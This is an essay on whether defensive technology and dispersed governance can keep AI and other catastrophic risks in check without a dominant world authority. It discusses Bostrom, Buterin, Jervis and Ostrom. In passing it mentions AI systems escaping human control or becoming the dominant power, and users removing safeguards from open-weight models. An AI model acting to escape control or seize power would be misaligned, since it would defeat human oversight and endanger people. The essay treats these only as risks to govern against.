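# Whether a well-defended world of many powers can coordinate on safety without a dominant authority

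## The question and the degrees of central authority

Independent powers often share an interest in avoiding a disaster but still fail to act on it. Political theorists have worried about this for centuries, mostly in connection with war. The worry now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), because several states and companies are building systems that some researchers think could escape human control. Some writers think a world with strong defensive technology and dispersed power can work out its own safety rules. Others think that certain dangers get through any defence, and that someone must be able to compel everyone to follow the rules.

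Suppose there are five states with no government above them. Each has hardened its computer networks, can produce vaccines within weeks, and has air and missile defences good enough that none of the other four could conquer or cripple it. Each also has the chips and engineers to build an AI system far more capable than any person, but its engineers can't promise to keep such a system under control. A failure in one country would spread to others. What would make all five wait to build such a system until somebody knows how to do it safely?

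*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) separates three dangers: a rival may overtake, the race may set off a war, and humans may lose control of AI altogether. Good defences help with the first two, because a state that nobody can conquer loses less by coming second, and its rivals gain less by striking it early. This assumes that the winner's AI could not overcome the defences, which the paper treats as an open question. Defences against other states do little about loss of control, which begins inside a country's own laboratories. They also don't remove the wish to be first. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the choice a leading developer may then face between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up the lead to somebody willing to take greater risks.

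### Terms

The five states make up a *multipolar world*, in which several independent actors hold decisive capabilities and none can compel all the others. The nine countries with nuclear weapons are a present-day example, since none can force the other eight to disarm. Political scientists usually count only states as actors, but the list has to be longer for AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) includes laboratories, technology companies, universities and open-source communities, none of which can coordinate AI development alone.

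The five also live in a *defended world*, where widely deployed protective technology makes most attacks fail. If somebody releases an engineered virus there, it is detected early, public buildings filter their air, and a vaccine arrives in time. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to reach such a world through defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power so that they stay ahead of those that harm people or concentrate power.

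*Residual risk* is the danger of catastrophe that remains once defences are in place. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study that gathered judgements from 272 experts over several rounds, gives some indication of its possible size. For five kinds of harm, the experts put the probability of catastrophe above 10 percent even under what the study calls "pragmatic mitigations". One of the five was weapons and cyberattacks. Another was the centralisation of power, so centralising power to reduce the other risks could increase this one. These figures are opinions, and pragmatic mitigations fall well short of a fully defended world, so the figures are weak evidence of how much danger would remain under Buterin's kind of defence.

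The five states face a *collective-action problem*, in which each gains by not contributing to something that would benefit them all. Climate is a familiar example, since every country would like a stable climate and would like the others to pay for it. With AI, the contribution is restraint, and a state that holds back gives up its lead. If all five were certain that going ahead would kill them, each would stop on its own. The problem arises because the danger is uncertain and disputed. A government that sees a 2 percent chance of disaster, and an 80 percent chance that some rival will go ahead regardless, may well decide to carry on, and the other four can reason the same way. Writers on AI call this *structural risk*, a danger that arises from the combined incentives of many actors, even though none of them intends harm.

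Central power comes in several forms that people easily confuse. A *hegemon* is a state strong enough to set and enforce rules for other states, which remain formally independent. Middlebury College's reference page *Hegemonic stability theory* gives the political scientist Stephen Krasner's two examples, the British Empire until the early twentieth century and the United States from then on. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. States create an *international authority* by agreement, give it the powers they choose to list, and can usually leave.

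### From informal norms to a singleton

Arrangements for keeping the five states in check differ in how far one agency can decide for the rest and make the decision stick. In ascending order:

| Arrangement | Who sets the limits | What happens to a power that breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| Informal norms | Nobody in particular; expectations grow out of practice | Others criticise it and trust it less |
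| Overlapping national and private rules | Governments at home, standards bodies, groups of companies | Domestic penalties where a domestic rule exists; exclusion from a group |
| Treaties that the parties police themselves | The signatories, by negotiation | Other signatories retaliate or withdraw |
| International body with inspection and enforcement powers | A body that the signatories set up | The body establishes the breach and imposes a penalty |
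| Hegemon | The strongest state | The hegemon punishes it |
| Singleton | The single highest agency | The agency stops it, and no rival can shelter it |

Norms require no institutions. After the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, for example, he tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on the subject. Bostrom points out that Szilard's colleagues would not keep quiet without a reason, but giving them the reason spread the dangerous knowledge.

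Overlapping national and private rules with no common authority above them are called *polycentric governance*, meaning rule-making by many partly independent centres of authority at several scales. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends starting with this approach, through bilateral deals such as those between the United States and Britain, consortia of AI laboratories and trials in single sectors. It argues that durable regimes often begin locally and widen as trust grows. The paper also concedes that under its own scheme, organisations may file detailed emergency plans that they have neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out.

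A treaty adds written obligations, so the parties need *verification*, a means of checking on one another. With no court or police above them, they also need a *self-enforcing agreement*, one that each party keeps because cheating or leaving would leave it worse off. Thomas Hobbes, writing in 1651, thought such leagues workable, though not necessarily lasting. He called them "profitable for the time they last", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed something firmer, close to an international body with powers of enforcement. The princes of Europe would form an irrevocable alliance with a permanent congress to judge their disputes, and all of them would take up arms, at common expense, against any member that defied it.

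Current proposals for AI draw on existing institutions. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for multinational protocols under which states could suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of a model or freeze financial flows. It bases the emergency part on the committee that the World Health Organization convenes for disease outbreaks. That committee is a somewhat weaker precedent than the comparison suggests, because it only advises countries and cannot give them orders.

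Several positions fall between the rows of the table:

- Immanuel Kant proposed a federation of free states that would not, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, acquire any power like that of a state. Scholars still argue about whether he thought it enough. *International Right and Kant's World-Federation* defends the federation against recent readings in which he holds a coercive world state to be morally required.
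- *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* describes a "group hegemon", a few great powers that jointly do the work of a dominant state, provided they have an institution that shapes their behaviour. Its subject is economic crises.
- *New Thinking on an Old Dream* grants that an all-powerful world state with a monopoly of nuclear weapons would carry an unacceptable risk of tyranny, and argues for a world government with limited powers.

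Bostrom allows that a moral code could amount to a singleton, the top of the scale, if it spread everywhere, told its followers to favour one another, and so made joining advantageous for everybody else. Such a world would have no central office. People who oppose a singleton nearly always object to an agency that can compel, so they may have no objection to this kind.

The upper rows can also come about without anyone choosing them. A state that won a decisive advantage from AI could, as Rendall and colleagues put it, take international relations from anarchy to hierarchy. An AI that escaped control might instead become the dominant power.

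### What counts as adequate

Few people in this dispute want central authority for its own sake. They disagree about the least amount that is adequate, and the best-known writers on either side are closer in their views than their reputations suggest. Bostrom, whose vulnerable world hypothesis underlies much of the case for strong global governance, does not say whether such governance would be desirable all things considered. His argument requires only the ability to solve coordination problems where failure would be devastating, which either a dominant superpower or strong multilateral institutions could provide. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), on the decentralised side, praises overlapping centres of authority for their resilience but still calls for treaties and standards bodies to secure coordination on existential risks, leaving societies free to experiment on other matters.

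The meaning of "adequate" depends on how bad a failure can be. Hobbes saw less need for a world state than for a national one, because quarrels between states did not bring the misery that lawlessness brings to individuals. People lived through the wars and their governments made new leagues. That reasoning assumes that people survive each failure and can try again. If a single failure can be final, an arrangement that works in most years may be worthless.

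Suppose *n* powers each have a yearly chance *p* of an irreversible accident, and the accidents are independent. The chance of getting through *T* years without one is (1 − *p*)^(*nT*). Five powers at 1 percent a year have a 61 percent chance of getting through a decade. Raising that to 95 percent would require each power to cut its yearly risk to about 0.1 percent. Bostrom states the general result that when many actors could each take some action on their own, the probability that at least one of them does approaches one as their number grows.

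On these figures a single power with the same 1 percent yearly risk would have a 90 percent chance of surviving the decade. This favours monopoly, but a single power could also become a permanent tyranny. Bostrom observes that when one state among many goes bad, others may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can emigrate, and better-run neighbours serve as a model for reform. A bad singleton faces none of these checks and might be stable forever. Adding a 4 percent yearly chance of such a tyranny would erase the single power's whole advantage over the five. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the five powers' risks would not be independent if they shared methods or were in the same race, but any estimate has to include both kinds of catastrophe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which considers how governments might carry out a long halt to AI development, names authoritarian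 control as a major risk of centralising computing power. It also raises the question of what recourse anybody would have if a party with sole control of AI development broke the agreement.

Dangers also differ in how much cheating an agreement can withstand. Greenhouse gases build up slowly, so a climate agreement can survive a few polluters and penalise them later. Bostrom argues that if one malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions, even a single state without proper safeguards would be unacceptable. Economists call protection of this second sort a *weakest-link good* because the actor who contributes least sets the level of protection for everyone. A central dispute is which case AI resembles, and the answer may differ from one AI danger to another.

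Bostrom warns that protection might have to be in place very soon after a danger becomes clear, or even before. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* draws a different lesson from the same time pressure, that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later. Creating an authority can also do harm. Rousseau admired Saint-Pierre's plan, but he thought that such a federation could be established only by revolution, and that it might do more harm in a moment than it would prevent for ages.

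An arrangement is adequate if it can be set up in time and keeps the chance of irreversible catastrophe low for as long as the danger lasts. That chance includes any catastrophe that the arrangement itself, or the struggle to establish it, could cause. Evidence can't settle how low the chance must be, because that is a question of values.

### Kinds of evidence

Formal models can show that self-interested actors would cooperate without an enforcer under stated assumptions, but not that any real government meets those assumptions. Controlled experiments with people and with AI agents can isolate one cause, such as the power to punish, but the players risk little and can start again after a bad round. Field studies of commons (shared resources such as fisheries) follow real users over long periods, although most of those users live in small communities that can survive a poor season.

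Treaties on the ozone layer, the climate and weapons involve states with serious interests at stake. There are few such treaties, and they differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which feature made one succeed, or whether a dominant state was responsible. Arms control is closest to AI in how much harm a failure could do, but its record is the easiest to misread, because a 1 percent yearly risk of nuclear war would still leave a 45 percent chance of eighty years without one. The experts Bostrom cites accordingly disagree about how great the danger was. One estimated that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war, while the international security scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the danger was always very small.

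The most direct evidence available is how AI companies and governments have behaved since 2023, but a few years is too short a time to tell lasting commitments from convenient ones. Studies of enforcement designs can show that inspectors could detect a breach, but not whether the states concerned would ever let inspectors in.

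## The argument that defence and dispersed governance suffice

No single writer sets out the whole argument. Buterin supplies most of the claims about technology, a political scientist's theory explains why secure states find it easier to trust one another, and students of local government explain why many authorities may do better than one. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Protective technology can make most attacks fail, whether they come through computers, pathogens, weapons or lies. This is an empirical claim about engineering.
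2. The protection can work without a trusted centre to run it. This too is empirical.
3. The defences can arrive before the dangers do. This is a forecast.
4. Powers that are hard to hurt find it easier to agree on restraint, and they survive if a partner cheats. This comes from theory, and history can test it.
5. Many partly independent authorities find better rules than a single one would, and their mistakes stay local. This is empirical, and the answer may vary from problem to problem.
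6. An agency able to compel everybody would bring a danger of catastrophe at least as great as the one it removed. This is empirical in principle, but nobody can run the trial.
7. If the two dangers are close in size, people should choose the one that leaves them free. This is a value judgement.

### Defences that need no trusted centre

Buterin set out his programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023), a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen in praise of technology and markets. He shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but doubts that the pursuit of profit alone will lead to the right technologies. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, already had a similar idea called differential technology development. Buterin puts more weight on a political claim, that free and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy. His examples are Switzerland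 and the highland peoples of Zomia in South-East Asia, whose mountains kept invaders out, and he contrasts them with the open Eurasian steppe. He picked these few cases himself. Afghanistan's mountains have also helped defeat invaders, but the country has not developed a constitution like Switzerland's.

He sorts defences into four classes:

| Class | Threat | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
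| Physical | War and the collapse of supply chains | Resilient infrastructure, self-sufficient local living, satellite internet such as Starlink |
| Biological | Natural and engineered disease | Air filtering, germ-killing ultraviolet light, wastewater monitoring, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is | Hardened operating systems, secure chips in phones, cryptographic proofs |
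| Information | Deception, where people disagree about who the attacker is | Community Notes, prediction markets |

Several of these defences work without anyone in charge. A zero-knowledge proof lets a person prove cryptographically that she is a citizen of some country without revealing her identity, so no office has to keep a file on her. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, displays the notes that users from across the political spectrum approve, so no editor decides what is true. But Starlink and Community Notes each run on one company's infrastructure, and that company could switch the defence off.

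Buterin wants to avoid a centre because "the center is often itself the source of risk", as he wrote in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). He points to Covid. Governments had funded research that made viruses more dangerous, and this may have caused the pandemic, though that theory is disputed. The World Health Organization also took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. In the 2023 essay he complained of plans to save the world by "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". OpenAI's board had just tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, without explaining why, and Buterin saw this as five unaccountable people making a momentous decision on secret information.

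Defence can also reduce how much cooperation a society needs. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades away after two months because filtered air has already slowed the virus and about 60 percent of people choose to wear masks when their air testers beep. The same mechanism would work in a real pandemic. If each patient would infect three others, people have to prevent two thirds of infections to stop the spread. If filtering halves that number to 1.5, preventing one third of the remaining infections is enough. A city could manage that without compulsion, even if many people ignored the advice.

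Someone still has to pay for defences such as filters. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, objected that safety is a public good which markets have always undersupplied, and that Buterin had not explained how to make it more profitable. Nielsen noted that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin's later answer includes a scheme called deep funding, in which human jurors compare pairs of projects and AI models compete to extend the jurors' judgements to thousands of others. This scheme divides up a fund but leaves open Nielsen's question of who would pay into it.

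### Liability and the soft pause

The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety. They argued that the world could build all these defences if it had fifty years, but that superintelligent AI might be only six years away, so somebody would also have to slow down harmful technology. He proposed two measures in reply in 2025.

One is legal liability, under which an AI's users, its developers and the firms that offer it as a service could have to pay for the harm it does. Buterin prefers this to detailed regulation because regulation goes out of date. For example, California's proposed safety law SB-1047 applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a state-of-the-art model for, by his account, $6 million. He would also make the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks liable, which would give everybody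 with a server or a biology laboratory a reason to secure it. But courts rarely hold armies liable, and Buterin considers armies the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. Courts also award damages only after the harm is done, so liability does little to deter a disaster that might leave nobody alive to sue.

For anyone who wants something stronger, he proposes a *soft pause*, a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a secure chip that lets it run only if it receives three cryptographic signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one would have no military ties. The same signatures would work on every machine in the world, so the three bodies could not shut down one country's data centres and leave another's running.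 Consumer devices would be exempt.

This proposal does give a central body a function. On the scale from informal norms to a singleton, it belongs with international bodies that have enforcement powers, although it could only stop everyone at once. It could not tax anyone, choose who builds what or exempt a favoured army. Buterin contrasts it with the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to win the race and then force China to accept limits. If the world has to restrict AI, Buterin wants the restriction to apply to everyone equally.

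Because all three bodies must sign under Buterin's scheme, any one of them can halt the world's industrial AI by refusing. If each had a 2 percent chance per year of refusing for a bad reason, such as blackmail or a coup at its headquarters, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 6 percent a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would make a wrongful shutdown much rarer, but a single cautious body could then no longer stop a dangerous project. The scheme would also require putting the secure chips into every industrial machine and preventing states from making machines without them. Buterin mentions random inspections, which states would have to allow.

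He regards both measures as temporary, since whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres in December 2025, Buterin answered that a "pause button" for later use would be better, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI Data* (2025). He has also suggested agreeing in advance on what would trigger a pause. An Israeli news report, Srugim's *הקריאה למאסק וצוקרברג* ("The call to Musk and Zuckerberg"), lists a global pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment caused by automation, and signs of lost control over the technology. Such triggers take some discretion away from whoever controls the pause. An unemployment trigger would take away more than a loss-of-control trigger, because statisticians can measure unemployment, while experts could argue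 for months over whether an AI was slipping out of control.

### Why defence could help rivals agree

Strong defences help states survive attacks, and the American political scientist Robert Jervis gave a reason to think they also help states cooperate. His *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) describes how one state's efforts to protect itself can frighten its neighbours into arming, which leaves all of them less safe. Jervis asked what makes a state willing to hold back when it can't be sure that others will. He argued that this depends partly on how much harm the state would suffer if others cheated, and strong defences reduce that harm.

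Suppose two powers are deciding whether to delay a dangerous AI system. Each scores 4 if both wait, 3 if it goes ahead while the other waits, 2 if both go ahead, and −10 if it waits while the other goes ahead and then overruns it. Waiting is the better choice only if a power thinks the chance that the other will wait is above 12/13, or about 92 percent. If good defences raise the −10 to 1, because a power that waited would keep its territory and its government, that threshold falls to 50 percent. But if going ahead alone scores 5 rather than 3, each power does better by going ahead whatever the other does, with or without the defences.

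Jervis distinguished four cases, according to whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether observers can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other:

- Attack has the advantage and looks the same as defence. Jervis called this "doubly dangerous". Every state that arms for safety looks like an aggressor, and striking first pays. He thought the years before 1914 came close to it, at least in the minds of the leaders.
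- Defence has the advantage but looks the same as attack. States still alarm one another, though each gains more security from its own weapons than its neighbours lose, so moderate states can all feel safe enough. Jervis thought most of history was like this, with strong fortresses and armies that could also march.
- Attack has the advantage but looks different. Peaceful states can show their intentions by buying only defensive weapons, and an aggressor's purchases give the others warning. Aggression can still succeed, and if the advantage is large enough even a peaceful state may decide to strike first.
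- Defence has the advantage and looks different. Jervis called this "doubly stable". Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and anyone who does so gives himself away.

Buterin's air filters belong in the last of these, because a country that cleans its indoor air threatens nobody. But a state that can shoot down its rival's missiles can attack with less fear of retaliation, so a missile shield may alarm its neighbours as much as new missiles would. Nielsen thinks classifying technologies as offensive or defensive will be "very tricky". He points out that countries with nuclear weapons have often described them as defensive, and that a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine. The problem is acute in cybersecurity, because a program that finds software flaws for its owner to repair will find the same flaws in everyone else's software.

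Moonshot AI, a company based in Beijing, has tried to separate the two. It deliberately left high-level offensive hacking out of the training data for its model Kimi 3.1, as iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reported in October 2026. Buterin praised the decision. British and American government institutes had already tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on a benchmark of offensive hacking, where it scored 32.2 percent against an average of 76.2 percent for the leading closed American models. Outsiders can evidently measure something like an offensive posture in an AI model, but they can't infer peaceful intentions from a low score, because a generally weaker model would score low too.

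The events of 1914 suggest a further condition, which is that defences make states readier to sign an agreement only if rivals know about them and believe they work. Military leaders went into the war believing that attack had the advantage, but trench warfare favoured the defender. Defences that rivals don't know about or don't believe in will still save lives once a war has started.

### Many centres of authority

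Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren began the theory of polycentric governance with a study of American cities, *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). Reformers at the time wanted to merge the overlapping councils, school boards and water districts around each city into one government. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren replied that different services work best at different scales, and that many separate bodies could form an orderly system by competing and making contracts with one another.

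Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and colleague, developed the theory further in her work on shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation canals. Nobody knows in advance which rules will work, so it helps if many groups try different ones and copy those that succeed. Local people know things that a distant ministry doesn't. If one body fails, another with overlapping duties may step in, and a bad rule harms one district instead of the whole country.

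The last two benefits depend on errors staying where they are made. Suppose five authorities each have an independent 10 percent chance of making a grave mistake. The chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000 if all five must get it wrong, but about 41 percent if any one mistake spreads to everybody. Dividing power among five authorities is therefore very safe for some problems and reckless for others. Defensive technology matters to the theory because it can contain mistakes. Good air filters and early detection, for example, can keep one country's laboratory leak from spreading to others.

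Elinor Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999) lists ways in which self-governing groups go wrong, including "local tyrannies", stagnation and difficulty managing resources that extend far beyond the group. For the last problem, she proposed adding larger bodies alongside the small ones. The American cities in the 1961 study could also turn to central mechanisms, such as state courts, when they quarrelled. Sovereign states have much weaker mechanisms, so anyone who applies the theory to world politics has to show that it works without strong ones.

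A safety agreement for AI would consist largely of decisions about harm. Buterin has also concluded from his own experience that decentralised groups find it far harder to penalise harm than to reward good work. He advised Gitcoin Grants, which supports projects around Ethereum by matching small donations in a way that rewards having many donors. When some of the money went to controversial social media personalities, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's share, but participants hated the idea. He thinks this difficulty is why even democratic organisations often leave decisions about harm to a central board.

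### Several AIs instead of one

The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies emerging technologies, applies similar reasoning to AI. In *Gaming the Future* (2022), Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson argue that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence, made up of people and institutions that cooperate voluntarily and keep one another in check. They want AI systems to join that order as participants. One of their models is the United States Constitution, which makes branches of government with conflicting interests watch each other. The technical equivalent is computer security that gives each program only the permissions it needs, so that a hostile or faulty program can do little damage.

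Buterin calls this approach "polytheistic AI" and doubts that it would last. Ethereum's community needed years of coordinated effort to stop any one program from dominating its network, and the share of the leading one, Prysm, fell from over 70 percent to under 45 percent. Many ordinary markets, by contrast, drift towards monopoly. An AI that could improve itself might pull ahead of the others so fast that nobody could restore the balance. Nielsen agrees, observing that information economies are very often winner-take-all.

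The doubt is central to the argument because Buterin, its best-known advocate, does not think a balance among independent superintelligences would be stable. He also accepts that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government can find every small group working with a few graphics chips. His long-term answer is for humans to merge with AI gradually, through brain implants and perhaps eventually by uploading minds to computers. Whether that is feasible, or would happen soon enough, is much more speculative than his claims about air filters.

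### The case against a single authority

Opponents of a single authority give several reasons for preferring dispersed power, even if it is hard to maintain.

Any agency that could stop everyone would be worth capturing. Somebody who wants to bend the rules for AI would need to win over only a few officials in a single authority, rather than the many governments and companies of a dispersed world. Capture can also take undramatic forms. Buterin expects that any government's safety rules will by default exempt its own army and the companies that work closely with it, and he notes that those who control the internet's choke points already use them to gather information and shut people out.

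An authority that turned tyrannical would also be harder to escape than past empires were. Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", to describe the freedom people had in distant provinces, where the ruler couldn't watch everyone and had to rely on local agents. AI could watch everyone and replace those agents, including soldiers who might refuse to fire. When Buterin wrote, OpenAI was serving over 100 million users with about 500 employees, and he fears that similar tools would let an elite of 500 control a country. Nielsen, however, is puzzled that Apple, Google and Microsoft behave far better than the East German secret police did, even though they know more about their users than it knew about its citizens. He finds the usual explanations unconvincing. Still, those companies have competitors and must obey laws they did not write, and a singleton would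 have neither constraint.

Even an honest authority can be wrong. When the World Health Organization was slow to accept that Covid was airborne, scientists and governments could disagree and act on their own view. An agency with the power to compel them would have imposed its error everywhere, leaving no country doing things differently to show what had gone wrong. If, as Bostrom observes, a bad singleton might last forever, such an agency's mistakes could be as final as the accidents it was set up to prevent.

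Duettmann, Miller and Peterson warn that the contest to become the authority is itself dangerous, because if one power seems about to gain permanent control, its rivals have a reason to attack while they still can. Buterin took up a milder version of the problem in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), his reply to the essayist Scott Alexander. Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). His fallback, "plan C", is for AI companies that care about safety to build up a lead, stop at the brink of superintelligence, and use that lead to make their system safe.

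Buterin thinks this is in practice the same plan as open nationalism, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good side race to get there first. He prefers "asymmetric weapons", an idea he takes from Alexander's own earlier writing. These are methods, such as honest debate, that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. A head start in AI, by contrast, helps whoever has it, whether they are right or wrong. If several laboratories each followed plan C, each would see the others as a danger and an arms race would result, according to the summary of his essay in EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

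Ordinary people may share his distrust. In 2023 Buterin asked his social media followers whether they would prefer one body to monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or everyone to wait ten years. A majority chose the delay in all nine polls, which varied the platform and the proposed monopolist. Nielsen pointed out that people who follow a founder of Ethereum tend to dislike central authority anyway. The question also took the delay for granted, though independent powers struggle to reach and enforce agreements of that kind.

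Buterin's 2026 alternative combines defences spread across society, cryptographic checks, international oversight and wide access to AI models whose trained parameters, or weights, are public. Open weights weaken any would-be monopolist and give more people defensive tools. But once a developer publishes them, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. That is one reason Moonshot's decision matters to him. He would much rather limit what a model can do than who may use it, because he fears a world in which people become second- or third-class citizens depending on which AI they are allowed to use. But Moonshot's decision binds no other laboratory, and if one published an equally capable model with the offensive skills left in, attackers would use that model.

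## The argument that some dangers outlast defence

The case for dispersed power depends on good defences arriving in time. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (released in 2018, published in a journal in 2019) is about inventions that may have no such defence. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks luck, more than careful policy, explains why nobody has drawn a black one.

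The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation has moved far enough out of the *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition, which describes the world today, has three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
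- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are involved.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest. A few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people (about 1.2 billion), or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is far short of extinction. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

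### Four types of vulnerability

A *Type-1* vulnerability arises when mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Bostrom's example is "easy nukes", a world in which anybody could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. A more destructive attack can be harder to carry out and still create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities might survive, but civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same team could make a pathogen in that time that kills billions from a single release.

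Better defence can remove some Type-1 vulnerabilities. Buterin's filters and vaccines might remove the one posed by a pathogen, if they kept the damage tolerable at an affordable price. Defence against bombs would probably only reduce the danger. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from mass destruction. One in a million of eight billion people is 8,000, and if each attacked one city, a defence that stopped 99 percent of the attacks would still leave 80 cities destroyed.

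Another approach is to shrink the residual, the group of people who want to attack. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant fraction of this group, so resisting totalitarianism would reduce it. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so the size of the effect remains unknown. Bostrom estimates that even halving the residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a disaster would take. If the number could lie anywhere from one to 10,000, a range of four orders of magnitude, halving the residual covers less than a third of one order and so changes the outcome in only 7 or 8 percent of cases.

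In a *Type-2a* vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so that whoever struck first would suffer fairly little damage. The right defence can largely remove this danger. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate, and nuclear strategists widely believe that this made the standoff more stable. Hardened missile silos were a riskier way to get the same protection, because a country with enough of them to survive an attack might also have enough missiles to launch a successful first strike.

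Type-2a also includes accidents that powerful actors have reasons to risk. Before the first nuclear test, physicists on the Manhattan Project checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. Bostrom asks what the project's leaders would have done if the calculations had left a 1 percent chance and settling the question would have taken another ten years. They might well have gone ahead, fearing that Hitler would get the bomb first. A country safe from German attack would have felt less pressure to test, but if it tested anyway, its defences would not have reduced the 1 percent risk. Bostrom puts the race to build superintelligence in this class.

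In a *Type-2b* vulnerability, many people each gain by doing slight damage, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, where temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C. Defence against attack does not reduce this danger. Cheap clean energy could remove it, but the scenario assumes that clean energy is expensive and that engineers can't cool the planet artificially. Suppose an action saves each person who takes it a fraction of a year's income, but civilisation collapses if half the world takes it. Bostrom guesses that saving less than 1 percent of a year's income could persuade that many people, and he notes how little most people give to global charity.

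A *Type-0* vulnerability is a hidden flaw in a technology that everyone thinks is worth using. For instance, a physics experiment might turn ordinary matter into "strange matter" and consume the planet. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute. Defence against attack doesn't help with Type-0 dangers, and central authority may not help much either, because Bostrom defines them as arising from technologies that even well-coordinated people would use, believing that the benefits outweighed the risks.

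### Why protective technology may not be enough

Bostrom favours speeding up protective technology, including outbreak monitoring and better air filters, both of which Buterin also wants. The order in which inventions appear matters even if every possible invention will eventually be made. But Bostrom doubts that speeding up protection is enough for long-lasting vulnerabilities, because an adequate protection may be far harder to develop than the weapon. Destruction may even remain easier than protection at *technological maturity*, when people have come close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. In that case further research would never close the gap. He suggests that protection against nuclear weapons may be technologically impossible.

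The balance can also shift as both sides invest more. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe took up this question in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), and two simple examples show why the answer may differ from one technology to another. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each search for them independently. The attacker gets in if he finds at least one flaw that the defender has missed:

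| Chance that each side finds any given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9 percent |
| 50 percent | 94 percent |
| 99 percent | 9 percent |

More searching for flaws in a program helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The defender's later advantage depends on the program having a fixed number of flaws and on its users installing the repairs. In practice, developers add new flaws with new features.

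A city can become less safe from missiles even when its defences grow in step with the attacker's arsenal. If interceptors stop each warhead with 90 percent probability, the chance that at least one of ten warheads gets through is 65 percent. If the attacker builds twenty warheads and the defender buys enough interceptors to keep the same success rate, the chance rises to 88 percent.

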